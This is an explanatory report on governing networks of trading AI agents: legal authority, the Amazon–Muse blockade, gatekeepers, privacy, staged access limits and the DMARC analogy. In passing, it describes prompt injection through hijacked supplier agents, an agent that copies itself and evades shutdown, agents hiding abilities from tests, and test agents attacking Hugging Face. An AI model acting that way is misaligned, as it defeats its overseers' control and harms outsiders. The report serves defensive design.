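In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even when no person reviewed what they did. It is less clear when an unwanted contract binds the principal. Under the general law of agency, a principal is bound by what it actually authorised, and sometimes by what it led the other side to believe it had authorised. If the company lowers its agent's limit to $10,000 and the agent then signs for $18,000, the agent has exceeded its actual authority, but the supplier could argue that it relied on a token that still showed a limit of $20,000.

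Implied consent is especially uncertain. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* finds no binding authority on whether an agent commits its principal to a website's terms simply by going ahead with a purchase. The protocol's promoters wrote this overview and do not offer it as legal advice.

European Union law also supports contracts made online, and its eIDAS regulation stops courts from rejecting a signature merely because it is electronic. But the rules on accepting online terms were developed for human customers, and according to the appendix, it is unsettled whether they extend to agents acting without human review. Consumer law can override some terms, but would rarely help a company that buys servers.

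In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them the next day. A majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange broke its contract by reversing them. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew. The programs followed fixed rules, so the case doesn't settle what happens when a language model chooses the terms. But it shows that a federation's power to reverse deals needs a clear basis in its agreement.

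The United Nations' trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, but it has legal force only where a country enacts it. Until the law is clearer, businesses can settle part of the question by contract. PYMNTS reports that Target treats an agent's choices as the customer's own. The server federation could similarly make each member responsible for any order its agent signs within its token's limit.

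### What an open federation lacks

Most of these arrangements depend on members agreeing to them in advance. An open federation may publish rules, but nobody can make a stranger keep records or take part in an investigation.

| Task | Closed federation | Open federation |
|---|---|---|
| Match records | The agreement sets one identifier and log format | Possible only with participants that chose the same format |
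| Obtain evidence | Members must release relevant entries | A stranger can refuse or disappear |
| Stop another party's agent | Members can suspend its access together | Each participant can only refuse its messages |
| Reverse a deal | The agreement sets cancellation and arbitration rules | The two sides must accept terms for each deal |
| Recover money | The company can pursue a known member | The company relies on escrow, a deposit or its own insurance |

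When the seller is a stranger, the company can rely only on measures it puts in place before the deal. It can keep its own signed log, refuse to order until the seller has signed the terms, and pay through an escrow provider it already knows. If the seller then vanishes, the provider can return the money without identifying the seller. Confidential data cannot be recovered this way, so the company should not send a stranger anything that would cause it serious harm if published.

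## Who should decide which agents may join?

Somebody has to control admission before a federation can suspend a member or make one pay for damage. Each service could decide whom to admit, or it could rely on a marketplace or payment network, a consortium of members, or the state. A federation can also try to operate without a gatekeeper. The choice matters because the power to exclude thieves can usually be used to exclude competitors.

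| Who decides | Strongest case | Means of enforcement | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each service | It suffers the harm and knows its own systems | Blocks traffic, closes accounts, sues under its terms | Shuts out rivals, and agents face different rules everywhere |
| Marketplace or payment network | It checks an agent once for many shops and can refund losses | Refuses payments or delists the agent | Operators become dependent on it and pay what it charges |
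| Consortium | The members who share the risk write the rules | Expels members under a contract | Established members vote against newcomers |
| State | It can cover everyone and attach legal responsibility | Revokes identities, with fines if a law provides for them | One mistaken or political decision bars an agent everywhere |
| Nobody | Anyone can enter without asking | Participants refuse to deal with an agent | Excluded operators return under new names |

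### Amazon's block on Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that shops and books appointments for its user, on 8 September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the service, and Meta declined. According to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), Amazon began blocking Muse on the night of 20 September. Shoppers who used Muse saw pop-up notices that it broke Amazon's terms.

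Amazon argues that an outside application that buys things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* lists Amazon's complaints: Meta never asked permission, and its AI shopper, Muse, doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Muse can also open account pages and order histories when a user tells it to. Amazon's terms for agents, as archived by ConductAtlas, require an agent to identify itself by name in every web request and to stay away if Amazon has asked it to.

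Meta did not immediately comment on the block, but its launch announcement had already addressed part of the complaint. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes secure storage that lets Muse use a password without seeing it. A separate program called Sentinel must approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and the user confirms each purchase. These safeguards are a reasonable answer to the worry that the model might leak a password, but they don't address the complaint that Muse fails to identify itself. The passwords also remain on Meta's infrastructure, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that a version Meta cannot see into was still in development at launch.

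Both companies have money at stake. Advertising brings Amazon $68.6 billion a year, and an agent that goes straight to the right product skips the adverts. Meta plans to charge retailers a commission on sales that Muse helps close, according to Xataka's *Amazon está negociando con Meta abrirle la puerta a Muse*. Amazon also runs its own shopping agents, and says the one that buys from other companies' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Yet Amazon defended the block by calling an opt-in requirement standard practice in food delivery and travel, so it appears to want a stricter rule for agents entering its own store.

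By late November, Meta and Amazon were negotiating. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that search results and advertising were two major factors in the talks, and that it was unclear whether they would reach a deal. Both companies declined to comment, so the report relies on unnamed sources. If the report is right, security objections were not the main obstacle, and better credentials alone would not have restored Muse's access.

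### How far the law supports a private gatekeeper

Amazon had already sued another AI company, Perplexity, over a shopping agent in its Comet browser. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. A lower court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site. On 4 August 2026 an appeals court lifted the ban, concluding that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. It leaves open other legal claims against Perplexity, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms with users. The court left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

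The ruling may not help Meta. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer and contacts Amazon from there, while Perplexity's servers only send back advice on where to click. Muse uses its own browser on a machine in Meta's cloud, so a court could decide that Meta is accessing Amazon's site, or it could treat the rented machine as the user's. The outcome would affect any operator that runs customers' agents in a data centre.

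The ruling also gives agents no right to enter. Amazon can still block any agent it can recognise, and customers who send one anyway may be in breach of contract.

### The limits of separate rules

Amazon requires agents to identify themselves in a line of text, but this rule works best on agents that comply. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares the requirement to stating one's name at an unmonitored door. An agent that omits the line looks like a person until Amazon notices something odd in its traffic, whereas Amazon can easily block one that includes it. Operators therefore have a reason to hide their agents unless they can expect fair treatment for identified ones. Amazon's policy for sellers' agents offers little assurance of this because, as PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* notes, Amazon can restrict access without a stated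 threshold or process.

Separate rules also create more work. If 50 agent developers each have to meet the requirements of 200 shops, they need 10,000 arrangements. With one shared protocol, each developer and each shop adapts once, for 250 adaptations in total.

A service still needs final control over access to its own systems. If a supplier's agent floods the server buyer's quote portal, the buyer has to cut it off within seconds, without waiting for a committee. This power is harder to justify when the service runs an agent that competes with those it excludes. Publishing the grounds for exclusion and applying them to its own agent would make it easier to tell whether the service excluded an agent for security or commercial reasons.

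### Payment networks and marketplaces

A payment network can check an agent once on behalf of many shops. Mastercard's Agent Pay, now running in Australia, works this way. When Mastercard announced it in 2025, the company said it would register and verify agents before they could pay. The network gives each registered agent a token that replaces the card number and is tied to that agent. The shop never handles the real number, and the network can cancel the token without disabling the customer's card.

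Payment companies can also compensate people when purchases go wrong. Muse pays through Link, Stripe's wallet, which creates a single-use card number. Link's protection covers lost or damaged goods and guarantees returns on eligible purchases. A company that pays for such losses has good reason to refuse careless agents.

The same incentive works against small operators. If vetting an agent costs $500 and a hobbyist's agent would bring in $3 a year in fees, a card network has no commercial reason to admit it, however safe it is. The network also controls only the payments it processes. It can't prevent an agent from copying a shop's prices or leaking a floor plan, and it has no say over a $200,000 server order paid for by bank transfer.

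A marketplace can control more, including the search results and the sellers' ratings, so its members come to depend on it. A seller with five years of good reviews on one marketplace may have to start with none on another, so it will accept higher fees or worse placement before it leaves. A failure of the marketplace also affects all its members. An outage could stop the server buyer from ordering from any of its twelve suppliers, even if the suppliers' own systems are all working.

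### A consortium of members

Members of a consortium know the trade and bear the losses when they admit a fraudulent applicant, but they also compete with applicants. If the server buyer and its twelve suppliers vote on whether to admit a cheap new supplier, the buyer has one vote in favour, and the twelve suppliers stand to lose sales.

Members who control a network's rules can use them to shut out competitors, as happened with payment cards. Visa and Mastercard were once associations owned by banks, and their rules barred member banks in the United States from issuing American Express or Discover cards. A US appeals court held in 2003 that these rules violated competition law. An agent consortium could reduce this risk by writing down its entry criteria and having an outsider apply them. It could also give buyers as much weight as sellers in its decisions.

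Firms can influence which agents join without voting on individual applicants. Xataka reports that Meta is preparing a standard with Shopify and Walmart for how users' agents communicate with shops' agents. Whoever writes such a standard can make it easier to implement for systems like their own than for others.

### China's national standard

In May 2026, China's market regulator and standards administration issued GB/Z 185-2026, a series of documents on connecting agents from different makers. It covers identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, and how agents find each other and use tools. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), counts eight documents, but most other reports count seven.

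The standard is not binding. Science and Technology Daily calls the documents "guiding technical documents", which is what the "Z" in the number stands for, and a Russian news report, *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа* (2026), describes them as recommendations without the force of law. Anews' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026) misleadingly calls the series a regulation. Still, on 8 May, three government bodies, including the internet regulator, called for stronger implementation of national standards for connecting agents. Operators may find the codes hard to avoid if large platforms or public buyers start requiring them.

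Under the standard, an agent registers, receives credentials and authenticates itself before it deals with other agents. An administrator can suspend, restore or revoke its identity. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that organisers issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries at a conference in Beijing in July. This is a small start, and the number issued does not show whether the codes reduce fraud.

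A state system can reach operators no company wants to serve. A government could issue an identity to someone running an agent at home, much as it issues passports to people who bring in no revenue. It can also link an agent to a company register and let courts enforce the link. But revoking an identity could shut an operator out of every service at once, and the operator might have to appeal to the government that revoked it. Governments would also have to decide whether to accept foreign agents' identities, including codes issued under the standard China plans to promote abroad.

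### NANDA and open registries

Project NANDA, which began at MIT, is designing an index for agents from any organisation. Raskar and colleagues describe the design in *Beyond DNS* (2025), named after the system that turns website names into network addresses. The index holds only a short signed record for each agent, with links to a longer description, called AgentFacts, that lists the agent's skills and addresses. Outside bodies can sign particular claims in the description, and the operator can change it without changing the index. A second link can point to a copy held by a third party, so people can read about an agent without revealing their interest to its operator.

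Companies and governments could run their own registries and connect them to the index, so no single body would have to vet every agent. A self-hosted agent could then get a listing without a platform's approval, but the listing would show only where to find the agent. It would not supply the common issuer that self-hosted agents lack. Exclusion would also be weak, because a seller removed from one registry could join another. When entry costs almost nothing, an open registry can fill up with empty and copied registrations like those on ERC-8004.

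### What accountability costs in privacy

Linking every agent to a person helps to find whoever caused harm, but it also makes everyone else's activities easier to track. Flanagan points out that an agent's instructions can reveal more than a browsing history. A list of airline websites suggests that someone is planning a trip, but the agent's instructions might also reveal that the traveller has a medical condition and is going to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. Businesses have secrets too. If the server buyer's agent shows the same identifier to sellers of servers, cooling units and land, those sellers could share information, work out that the buyer is planning a data centre and raise their prices.

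**Selective disclosure** lets the holder of a credential show one fact from it and hide the rest. Suppose an issuer checks a small seller's name, home address and insurance. It combines each fact with a different random number, computes a fingerprint of each combination and signs the list of fingerprints. The seller can then prove that she has insurance by revealing that fact and its random number. The buyer recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it is on the signed list. The random numbers stop the buyer from discovering her name by computing the fingerprints of common names until one matches.

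The signed list looks the same every time, so two buyers can still tell that they dealt with the same seller. The issuer can prevent this by giving the seller a batch of single-use credentials. More advanced schemes let her prove that she has a valid signature without showing it.

If a seller takes a buyer's money and vanishes, the buyer needs a way to find her. She could use a different pseudonym with each buyer and attach her real identity in encrypted form, with a proof that it matches the identity the issuer checked. Only a designated authority could decrypt it, after seeing evidence of fraud. Everyone has to trust the issuer to check identities properly. They must also trust the authority to reveal a seller's identity when, and only when, the evidence justifies it, and to keep its key safe, because anyone who stole the key could unmask every seller.

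Dividing the key among five bodies, any three of which can open a pseudonym together, reduces that danger. If each has a 5% chance of a break-in and the break-ins are independent, a thief has about a 0.12% chance of getting three or more shares. That chance will be higher if all five use the same software. However, three uncooperative bodies can block a justified request.

These protections don't hide the information needed to complete a purchase. The seller needs a delivery address, and someone has to process the payment. Link's one-time card hides the customer's own card from the shop but not from Link. Similarly, Muse keeps a password from the model, but Meta's infrastructure still carries the user's dealings with every shop. Meta says it doesn't share this data with its advertising systems, but users have few ways to check.

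### Do protocol safeguards make gatekeepers unnecessary?

Protocol safeguards remove some reasons for having a gatekeeper. Escrow, for example, lets a buyer deal with an unknown seller. But the buyer must still choose an escrow provider, and a seller that the provider refuses to serve loses the sale. Other parts of an open system involve similar choices.

- **Issuers.** On the web, browser makers decide which certificate issuers to accept. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established issuer, because of repeated compliance failures.
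- **Validators.** Someone has to say whose inspection counts as proof of delivery, since a blockchain, as Zhu and colleagues accept, cannot tell whether a piece of information is true.
- **Default registries.** Anyone may be free to start a new registry. If most buying agents search only the one that came with their software, a seller missing from it will get few orders.
- **Protocol changes.** In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain and took millions of dollars' worth of its currency. Developers proposed a change that returned the money, and most of the network adopted it. Those who objected carried on with the old version as a separate currency.

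The claim is therefore wrong if it means that nobody decides who can take part. A weaker, more plausible claim is that protocol safeguards can divide that power among several bodies and make each one easier to replace. The Ethereum objectors could at least leave with a working copy of the system, whereas Amazon's customers can't take its catalogue elsewhere.

How much an operator loses by being excluded is a better measure of a gatekeeper's danger than whether the system is described as open. A seller turned away by one of several escrow providers may need a day to sign up with another, but removal from a registry that every buyer searches could end the seller's business. A gatekeeper with that much power should give reasons for its decisions, let operators take their records elsewhere, and let them appeal to someone who doesn't compete with them. It can still suspend a dangerous agent immediately,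 as long as the appeal follows within days.

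## Which safeguards must be in place before each widening of access?

A safeguard has to be working before anyone gets the access that makes it necessary. If the server company sets up escrow only after a stranger has taken its money, escrow cannot recover that money. The company therefore has to know which protections are essential before it lets anyone new in.

The table below applies the test for a mandatory safeguard to seven kinds of protection. It is a synthesis of the evidence on each kind, not an existing standard. "Depends on stakes" means the safeguard becomes mandatory if agents can do serious harm in the way described. "Unavailable" means nobody can yet provide it in that regime.

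| Safeguard | Trusted operator | Closed federation | Open federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: software outside the model enforces limits | Mandatory. An agent can overspend before anyone reacts | Mandatory. A supplier's hijacked agent can mislead the buying agent | Mandatory. The limits cap what a stranger can take |
| Identity limits: one party cannot count as many | Depends on stakes. The operator issues every identity but may need to cap how many copies an agent starts | Mandatory. Votes and contracts fail if members can hide who owns them | Unavailable. Nobody can reliably count strangers, so a cap on total losses has to take its place |
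| Message handling: a message never counts as permission | Depends on stakes. Mandatory if agents read outside text and can pay or disclose secrets | Mandatory. A vetted supplier's agent can pass on an injection | Mandatory. An attacker can keep sending messages until one works |
| Collective decisions: a few liars cannot settle the outcome | Depends on stakes. The operator can overrule its agents unless they act at once | Depends on stakes. Mandatory if a vote can release money or expel a member | Unavailable by headcount. One party may hold most of the votes |
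| Records that agents cannot alter | Mandatory. Without them, nobody knows which agent to stop | Mandatory. A claim under the contract needs evidence | Mandatory for the company's own log. Nobody can make a stranger keep one |
| Halting | Mandatory. Nothing else stops an agent that has got past its limits | Mandatory. Members must be able to cut off a hijacked member | Mandatory for the company's own agents. Nobody can stop every stranger's agent |
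| Redress | Depends on stakes. The company can correct its own records but not recall what has left | Depends on stakes. Courts can recover most losses, but not from a supplier that cannot pay | Mandatory above a small cap. The seller may vanish, so someone else must hold the money |

The company can meet every mandatory entry in the open column with its own software or with help from an escrow provider it already knows. It can do nothing about the two unavailable entries, so it has to arrange its business to work without them. No important decision should depend on how many strangers support it, and the company should not treat quotes from three strangers as independent.

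The requirements in the closed column are the most debatable. Suppose the company pays $200,000 in advance to a vetted supplier that owns only $50,000 of assets. If the supplier goes bankrupt, a court cannot recover the other $150,000, so escrow is mandatory for that order even though the supplier is a known member. A $2,000 order from the same supplier doesn't need escrow.

Identity limits may be needed even under one operator. Reid and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. The measures they list against it include caps on the number of agents and on what agents can spend over time.

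### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the company runs its buying agent through 300 simulated purchases from hostile sellers, and none ends in a serious failure. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)^300

At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of a clean record is 4.9%, and at higher rates it is even lower. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

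A serious failure rate just under 1% could still be too high. At 5,000 orders a year, the agent would have almost 50 serious failures, so the trials can't replace a limit on losses.

The result is also weaker if the trials resemble one another. If the testers wrote 30 scenarios and ran each ten times, and the agent does the same thing in all ten runs of a scenario, they have only 30 useful trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. Retaking the test weakens the result too. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing the whole test on one attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. After a failure and a repair, the testers should therefore use new scenarios and report the earlier failure along with the new result.

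These trials give little evidence about an attacker who waits. A seller who fills ten small orders and then steals the payment for a large one would behave perfectly in 300 trials of one small order each. The company can add longer trials that end with a large order, but an attacker might wait for the twentieth order or for a week when the engineers are away. Reid and colleagues explain that one example is enough to show that an agent has an ability, but testing cannot show that it lacks an ability its owner wants to hide.

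One recommendation is to test how well the company's system withstands a capable attacker. The company can assume that every seller will steal at the worst moment and check that the loss stays within the limit.

### Why a limit per identity is not enough

Suppose the payment system lets the buying agent pay each new seller at most $200 before delivery. Someone with 500 identities can take

500 × $200 = $100,000

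The company should therefore also cap its payments to each principal, for example at $500, and its total payments to all strangers, at $2,000. If the company can tell that the 500 identities have one owner, the attacker gets no more than $500. If the attacker has hidden the connection with shell companies, the total cap limits the loss to $2,000.

The spending limit should apply to the total paid for goods that have not yet arrived, and it should not reset on a schedule. A $2,000 limit that resets every week allows a loss of $104,000 in a year. If each payment counts against the limit until the goods arrive and pass a test, a theft uses up part of the limit until a person investigates and decides to restore it.

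A total limit also lets an attacker shut out honest newcomers. Ten sellers who each take $200 and deliver late would use up the whole $2,000. The company could reserve half of the allowance for sellers that a trusted issuer vouches for, so that anonymous sellers couldn't use up all of it.

For confidential files, the sensible limit for strangers is zero.

### Six stages

The company can widen access in six stages. Before each stage, it has to pass a stage gate, which sets out the safeguards that must work, the evidence that they do, the amount at risk and the conditions for returning to an earlier stage. Every stage keeps the earlier safeguards. The dollar amounts are examples for the server buyer, and another organisation should choose sums it could lose without serious harm.

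| Stage | Added safeguards | Evidence before it opens | Exposure limit | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One operator | Limits outside the model, protected logs, a working stop | The payment system rejects every excessive order, and the stop reaches every sub-agent | $10,000 per order | An agent gets past a limit or alters a log |
| 2. Simulated outsiders | A test network with no route out | Testers who take the model's place cannot get out | No real money, secrets or suppliers | A test agent reaches any outside system |
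| 3. A few contracted members | Credentials, matching records, terms for suspension and liability | 300 varied hostile trials without a serious failure, and a joint emergency drill | $20,000 undelivered per supplier, $100,000 in all | Members cannot trace an order or suspend an agent within an agreed time |
| 4. Vetted self-registration | Ownership checks, limits for newcomers, appeals | Vetting catches test applicants with false papers or hidden owners | $2,000 undelivered per new principal, $20,000 for all newcomers | Vetting admits a fraudulent applicant |
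| 5. Strangers, for small and reversible deals | Isolated readers, a total cap, no access to secrets or votes | Testers with 500 identities cannot exceed the total | $200 per identity, $500 per principal, $2,000 in all | Thefts use up half of the total |
| 6. Wider authority for strangers | Escrow, independent delivery checks, signed terms | Test disputes return the money, even when the seller vanishes | $20,000 per order in escrow, with the $2,000 total for unsecured payments unchanged | Escrow fails to return money that the company is owed |

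**Simulated outsiders** can cause real harm if the test network leaks, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Reid and colleagues recommend containment testing, in which people take the model's place and try to get around its restrictions. Once the network is secure, the testers can build selling agents that make mistakes, carry prompt injections, bluff, collude or pose as several firms. They will have to write many of these tests themselves because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks.

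The testers should also measure how long the monitor takes to report an injected fake anomaly and what share of permission changes take effect before a deadline. Ko and colleagues propose both measures. If the company withdraws an agent's authority to buy and one of its systems still accepts the old permission an hour later, the company isn't ready for outside members.

**Contracted members** bring agents that the company did not design and may have imitated inaccurately. Reid and colleagues therefore want the federation to provide a shared test environment where members' actual agents meet. The company can then begin using real quotes. For the first month, the buying agent only drafts orders, and a member of staff decides whether to send each one.

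With **self-registration**, applicants accept standard terms instead of negotiating individual contracts, and someone checks who owns each applicant before it can trade. The company can raise a newcomer's limit as the newcomer completes orders, but never above what the company could recover from that firm. Otherwise, a patient fraudster could earn a large limit through cheap honest trades.

**Strangers** may quote for cables and other standard parts that the company can return. The unsecured $200 covers returns that fail because the seller has disappeared. Any later increase in the size of strangers' orders should be based on better payment protection rather than a longer good record. Escrow can make an order a hundred times larger without increasing the amount a thief could take.

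Many organisations should stop before the last stage. If thirty vetted suppliers give the server buyer enough competition, dealing with strangers would add risk for little benefit.

### Keeping the way back open

A company that depends on strangers for 60% of its cables will hesitate to shut them out when something goes wrong. It could limit purchases from strangers to 10% of each product and have staff place some orders by hand every month, so that the older way of buying still works.

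Software should be able to narrow access by itself, but only a person should widen it again. The company loses a few small deals if the payment system cuts strangers' limits after a false alarm, but it may lose much more if the system raises them by mistake. The person who approves a wider stage also shouldn't earn a bonus for the volume of trade.

Test results go out of date as an agent's surroundings change. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents, but six months later may have to compete with dozens that use different strategies. Surroundings do change this quickly. Reid and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of the tools on MCP servers in early 2025 and in 62% a year later.

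Approval should therefore expire after a fixed time, perhaps six months, and whenever the company changes its own model. Strangers can change their models without telling anyone, but the company can partly compensate by comparing its buying agent's recent decisions with earlier ones. A sudden rise in the prices the agent pays, or in how often it reaches its limits, may be the first sign that sellers have changed their models.

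### What happened when email tightened its rules

Email safeguards have tightened in stages, with published measurements. Anyone can type any address into the "From" line of an email, so a criminal can send a message that appears to come from a bank. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) lets the owner of an internet domain publish a policy for messages that use its name but fail an authentication check. The owner can request no special treatment ("none"), ask receivers to treat the message as suspicious, usually by putting it in the spam folder ("quarantine"), or ask them to refuse it ("reject").

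Domain owners usually begin with monitoring. Herr and Levine's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (2026), the current standard, defines this as a policy of "none" combined with regular reports from receivers. The reports show the owner who is misusing its domain name and which legitimate messages fail the check, such as invoices from an outside billing service. The owner fixes these failures and then decides whether to ask receivers to enforce the policy.

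Google and Yahoo announced in October 2023 that bulk senders would have to meet new authentication requirements, including a DMARC policy, from February 2024, according to AutoSPF's *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate*. Microsoft later set a similar rule. Gmail at first gave warnings, then began rejecting messages that break the rules in November 2025, according to DMARC Report, a trade site.

EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found that the share of the 1.8 million most popular domains with a valid record rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 52.1% in early 2026. But only 22.9% had a policy requesting that receivers quarantine or reject any mail. EasyDMARC sells services that help owners enforce their policies, so it benefits from drawing attention to this gap, but an independent count also found one. Berezin, writing for RIPE Labs, reported that 46.9% of domains with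 a record enforced it fully, and that this share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days.

Many of the rest do not even meet the standard's definition of monitoring mode, because nobody sends them reports. In Berezin's data, 90,746 domains publish a record that contains only the policy "none" and no address for reports. That is about a fifth of the 458,467 domains with a record, a total from the version of his article on the Internet Society's website.

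The large providers' rules explain much of this. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft all accept a policy of "none", according to DMARCguard, a vendor's site. Senders did only what the rules required. An agent federation would probably see the same result if it let members log violations of a safeguard without ever blocking them. When a member joins, the federation should set a date for blocking to start, for example after sixty days of logging what the safeguard would have blocked.

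The mandates had an effect. Google reported 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail in 2024, a fall of 65%. But this figure does not measure fraud, because a criminal can register a domain, authenticate it correctly and send fraudulent mail from it.

Strict enforcement can also block legitimate mail. Mailing lists often alter messages before forwarding them, which can make authentication fail. According to PowerDMARC's *DMARC RFC 9989, 9990, and 9991 Replace RFC 7489*, the 2026 standard advises against a "reject" policy for domains whose users often write to such lists. A federation's gates likewise need conditions for relaxing a safeguard that blocks too many honest members.

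### Where the comparison with email fails

Email was open to everyone long before DMARC, so a domain owner who began by monitoring added no new danger. The server company, however, would be opening a system that is now closed, and strangers admitted with full authority could steal from it while it monitored them. Safeguards can start in monitoring mode only while other limits keep the possible loss small.

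DMARC also checks much less than an agent federation needs. A pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the use of its name, but Herr and Levine state that it does not guarantee the message is safe. The standard does not cover message content or names that resemble a trusted one. If a supplier's agent were hijacked and sent a false bank account with genuine credentials, it would pass the equivalent check.

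An email receiver may ignore the domain owner's DMARC policy, which is tolerable when the result is one more message in someone's inbox. It would not be tolerable for a payment system to treat a spending limit as optional. The company can also control a gradual opening more precisely than a domain owner could, because its payment system can enforce its own percentages and caps. DMARC once had an option for applying a policy to only a percentage of failing messages, but it relied on receivers to carry it out, and the revision described in *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) dropped it.

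A few mailbox providers receive so much of the world's email that bulk senders had to accept their terms. Agents from different companies have no comparable group of receivers, so a federation cannot count on a large firm to impose rules on everyone.

### Should deployment pause, stay narrow or open gradually?

In a July 2025 preprint, Ko and colleagues urged the field to pause deployment at scale until it had defences for the seven challenges they describe. They argue that the early internet put connection before security, and that decades of malware and late repairs followed. The history of email supports their argument, since the email authentication protocol DMARC reached the standards track only in 2026. In the conclusion of a revised version, they ask only that security become "a first-class design constraint".

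A pause makes sense for uses that depend on a safeguard nobody can provide, such as letting strangers vote on who receives a payment, but a general pause would be too strict. One of the seven challenges is to trace a piece of information through a model's internal workings, which the company doesn't need to solve before it spends $200 on cables. Also, only careful operators would follow a voluntary pause. But because the pause applies only "at scale", it would still allow simulations and small trials, so a supporter could accept the early stages and still object to the last two.

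Reid and colleagues say an organisation in an open environment can choose either a narrow agent or a freer one that relies on voluntary shared governance. The infrastructure for shared governance is still immature, so the narrow agent is the better default today.

The narrow design sacrifices flexibility, because an agent that can only fill in a form for cables won't find a cheaper way to build the data centre. Voluntary governance could recover some of that flexibility, but it covers only those who join, and fraudsters can join too. Reid and colleagues therefore advise an organisation to deal only through trusted infrastructure and still treat every counterparty as untrusted. They also advise it to write down whom its agents may deal with, for what stakes, after what checks and when they must withdraw. Such a policy contains most of what a stage gate needs.

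In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) examine the whole market instead of one organisation. They call a market in which agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy", and its "permeability" is how easily events pass between it and the human economy. On the present course, they expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge without anyone designing it. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden stock market collapse in which automated trading is thought to have played a central part.

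One proposed safeguard is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Suppose agents trade computing time in credits, and an exchange desk converts at most $50,000 of them a day. If a pricing error makes the credits worthless overnight, holders can't all exchange them for dollars at once, and people have time to stop trading before the losses spread. The controls work less well for physical goods. A server supplier, for example, has to pay its factory in dollars, so it must convert most of what it earns.

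This approach addresses a danger that the server buyer's gates cannot. If 1,000 companies each limit unsecured payments to strangers to $2,000, one attacker who deceives them all can still take $2 million. Tomašev and colleagues point out that permeability results from everyone's choices and that no single actor controls it, so changing it requires joint action. The weak point of their proposal is that they don't show who could get all the operators to agree. They offer a framework and scenarios but don't test the currency.

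They do not want a complete barrier, because a sealed agent economy would be useless to people. They suggest that agents for higher-risk sectors may need testing in a sealed environment first, while agents for low-risk uses may not. The server buyer's path follows the same principle, with simulated outsiders coming before real ones.

### Can only real use show which safeguards work?

A developer might object that gating access delays the experience needed to design the gates. Testers can simulate only the attacks they think of, and an attacker with money to gain will try others. People have also learned things from real use that were hard to learn in advance. Researchers could measure how many registrations in the ERC-8004 registry were empty, and how little it cost to change a score, only after the registry opened. Domain owners learn from DMARC reports about legitimate senders they had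 forgotten.

Simulation does have limits, but they don't justify full access. A company learns from real use only about the frauds it detects, so it learns nothing yet from an attacker who is waiting for a larger order. A trial with no money at stake gives thieves no reason to attack. Small real payments are therefore worth making, even though some will be lost. A total limit of $2,000 on these payments caps how much the company can lose to theft.

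Learning from real use may also harm outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A company that wants to learn this way should therefore choose actions that could harm only itself or participants who have accepted the risk.

Within those limits, the company could run an experiment that passes a random half of strangers' quotes through an injection filter and leaves the other half unfiltered, while the same payment limits protect both. It would soon see how many honest offers the filter discards, but measuring how many attacks it stops would take longer because attacks are rarer. The company should not test the payment limits by removing them for half of the sellers, because a single theft in that group could cost more than the company can afford to lose.
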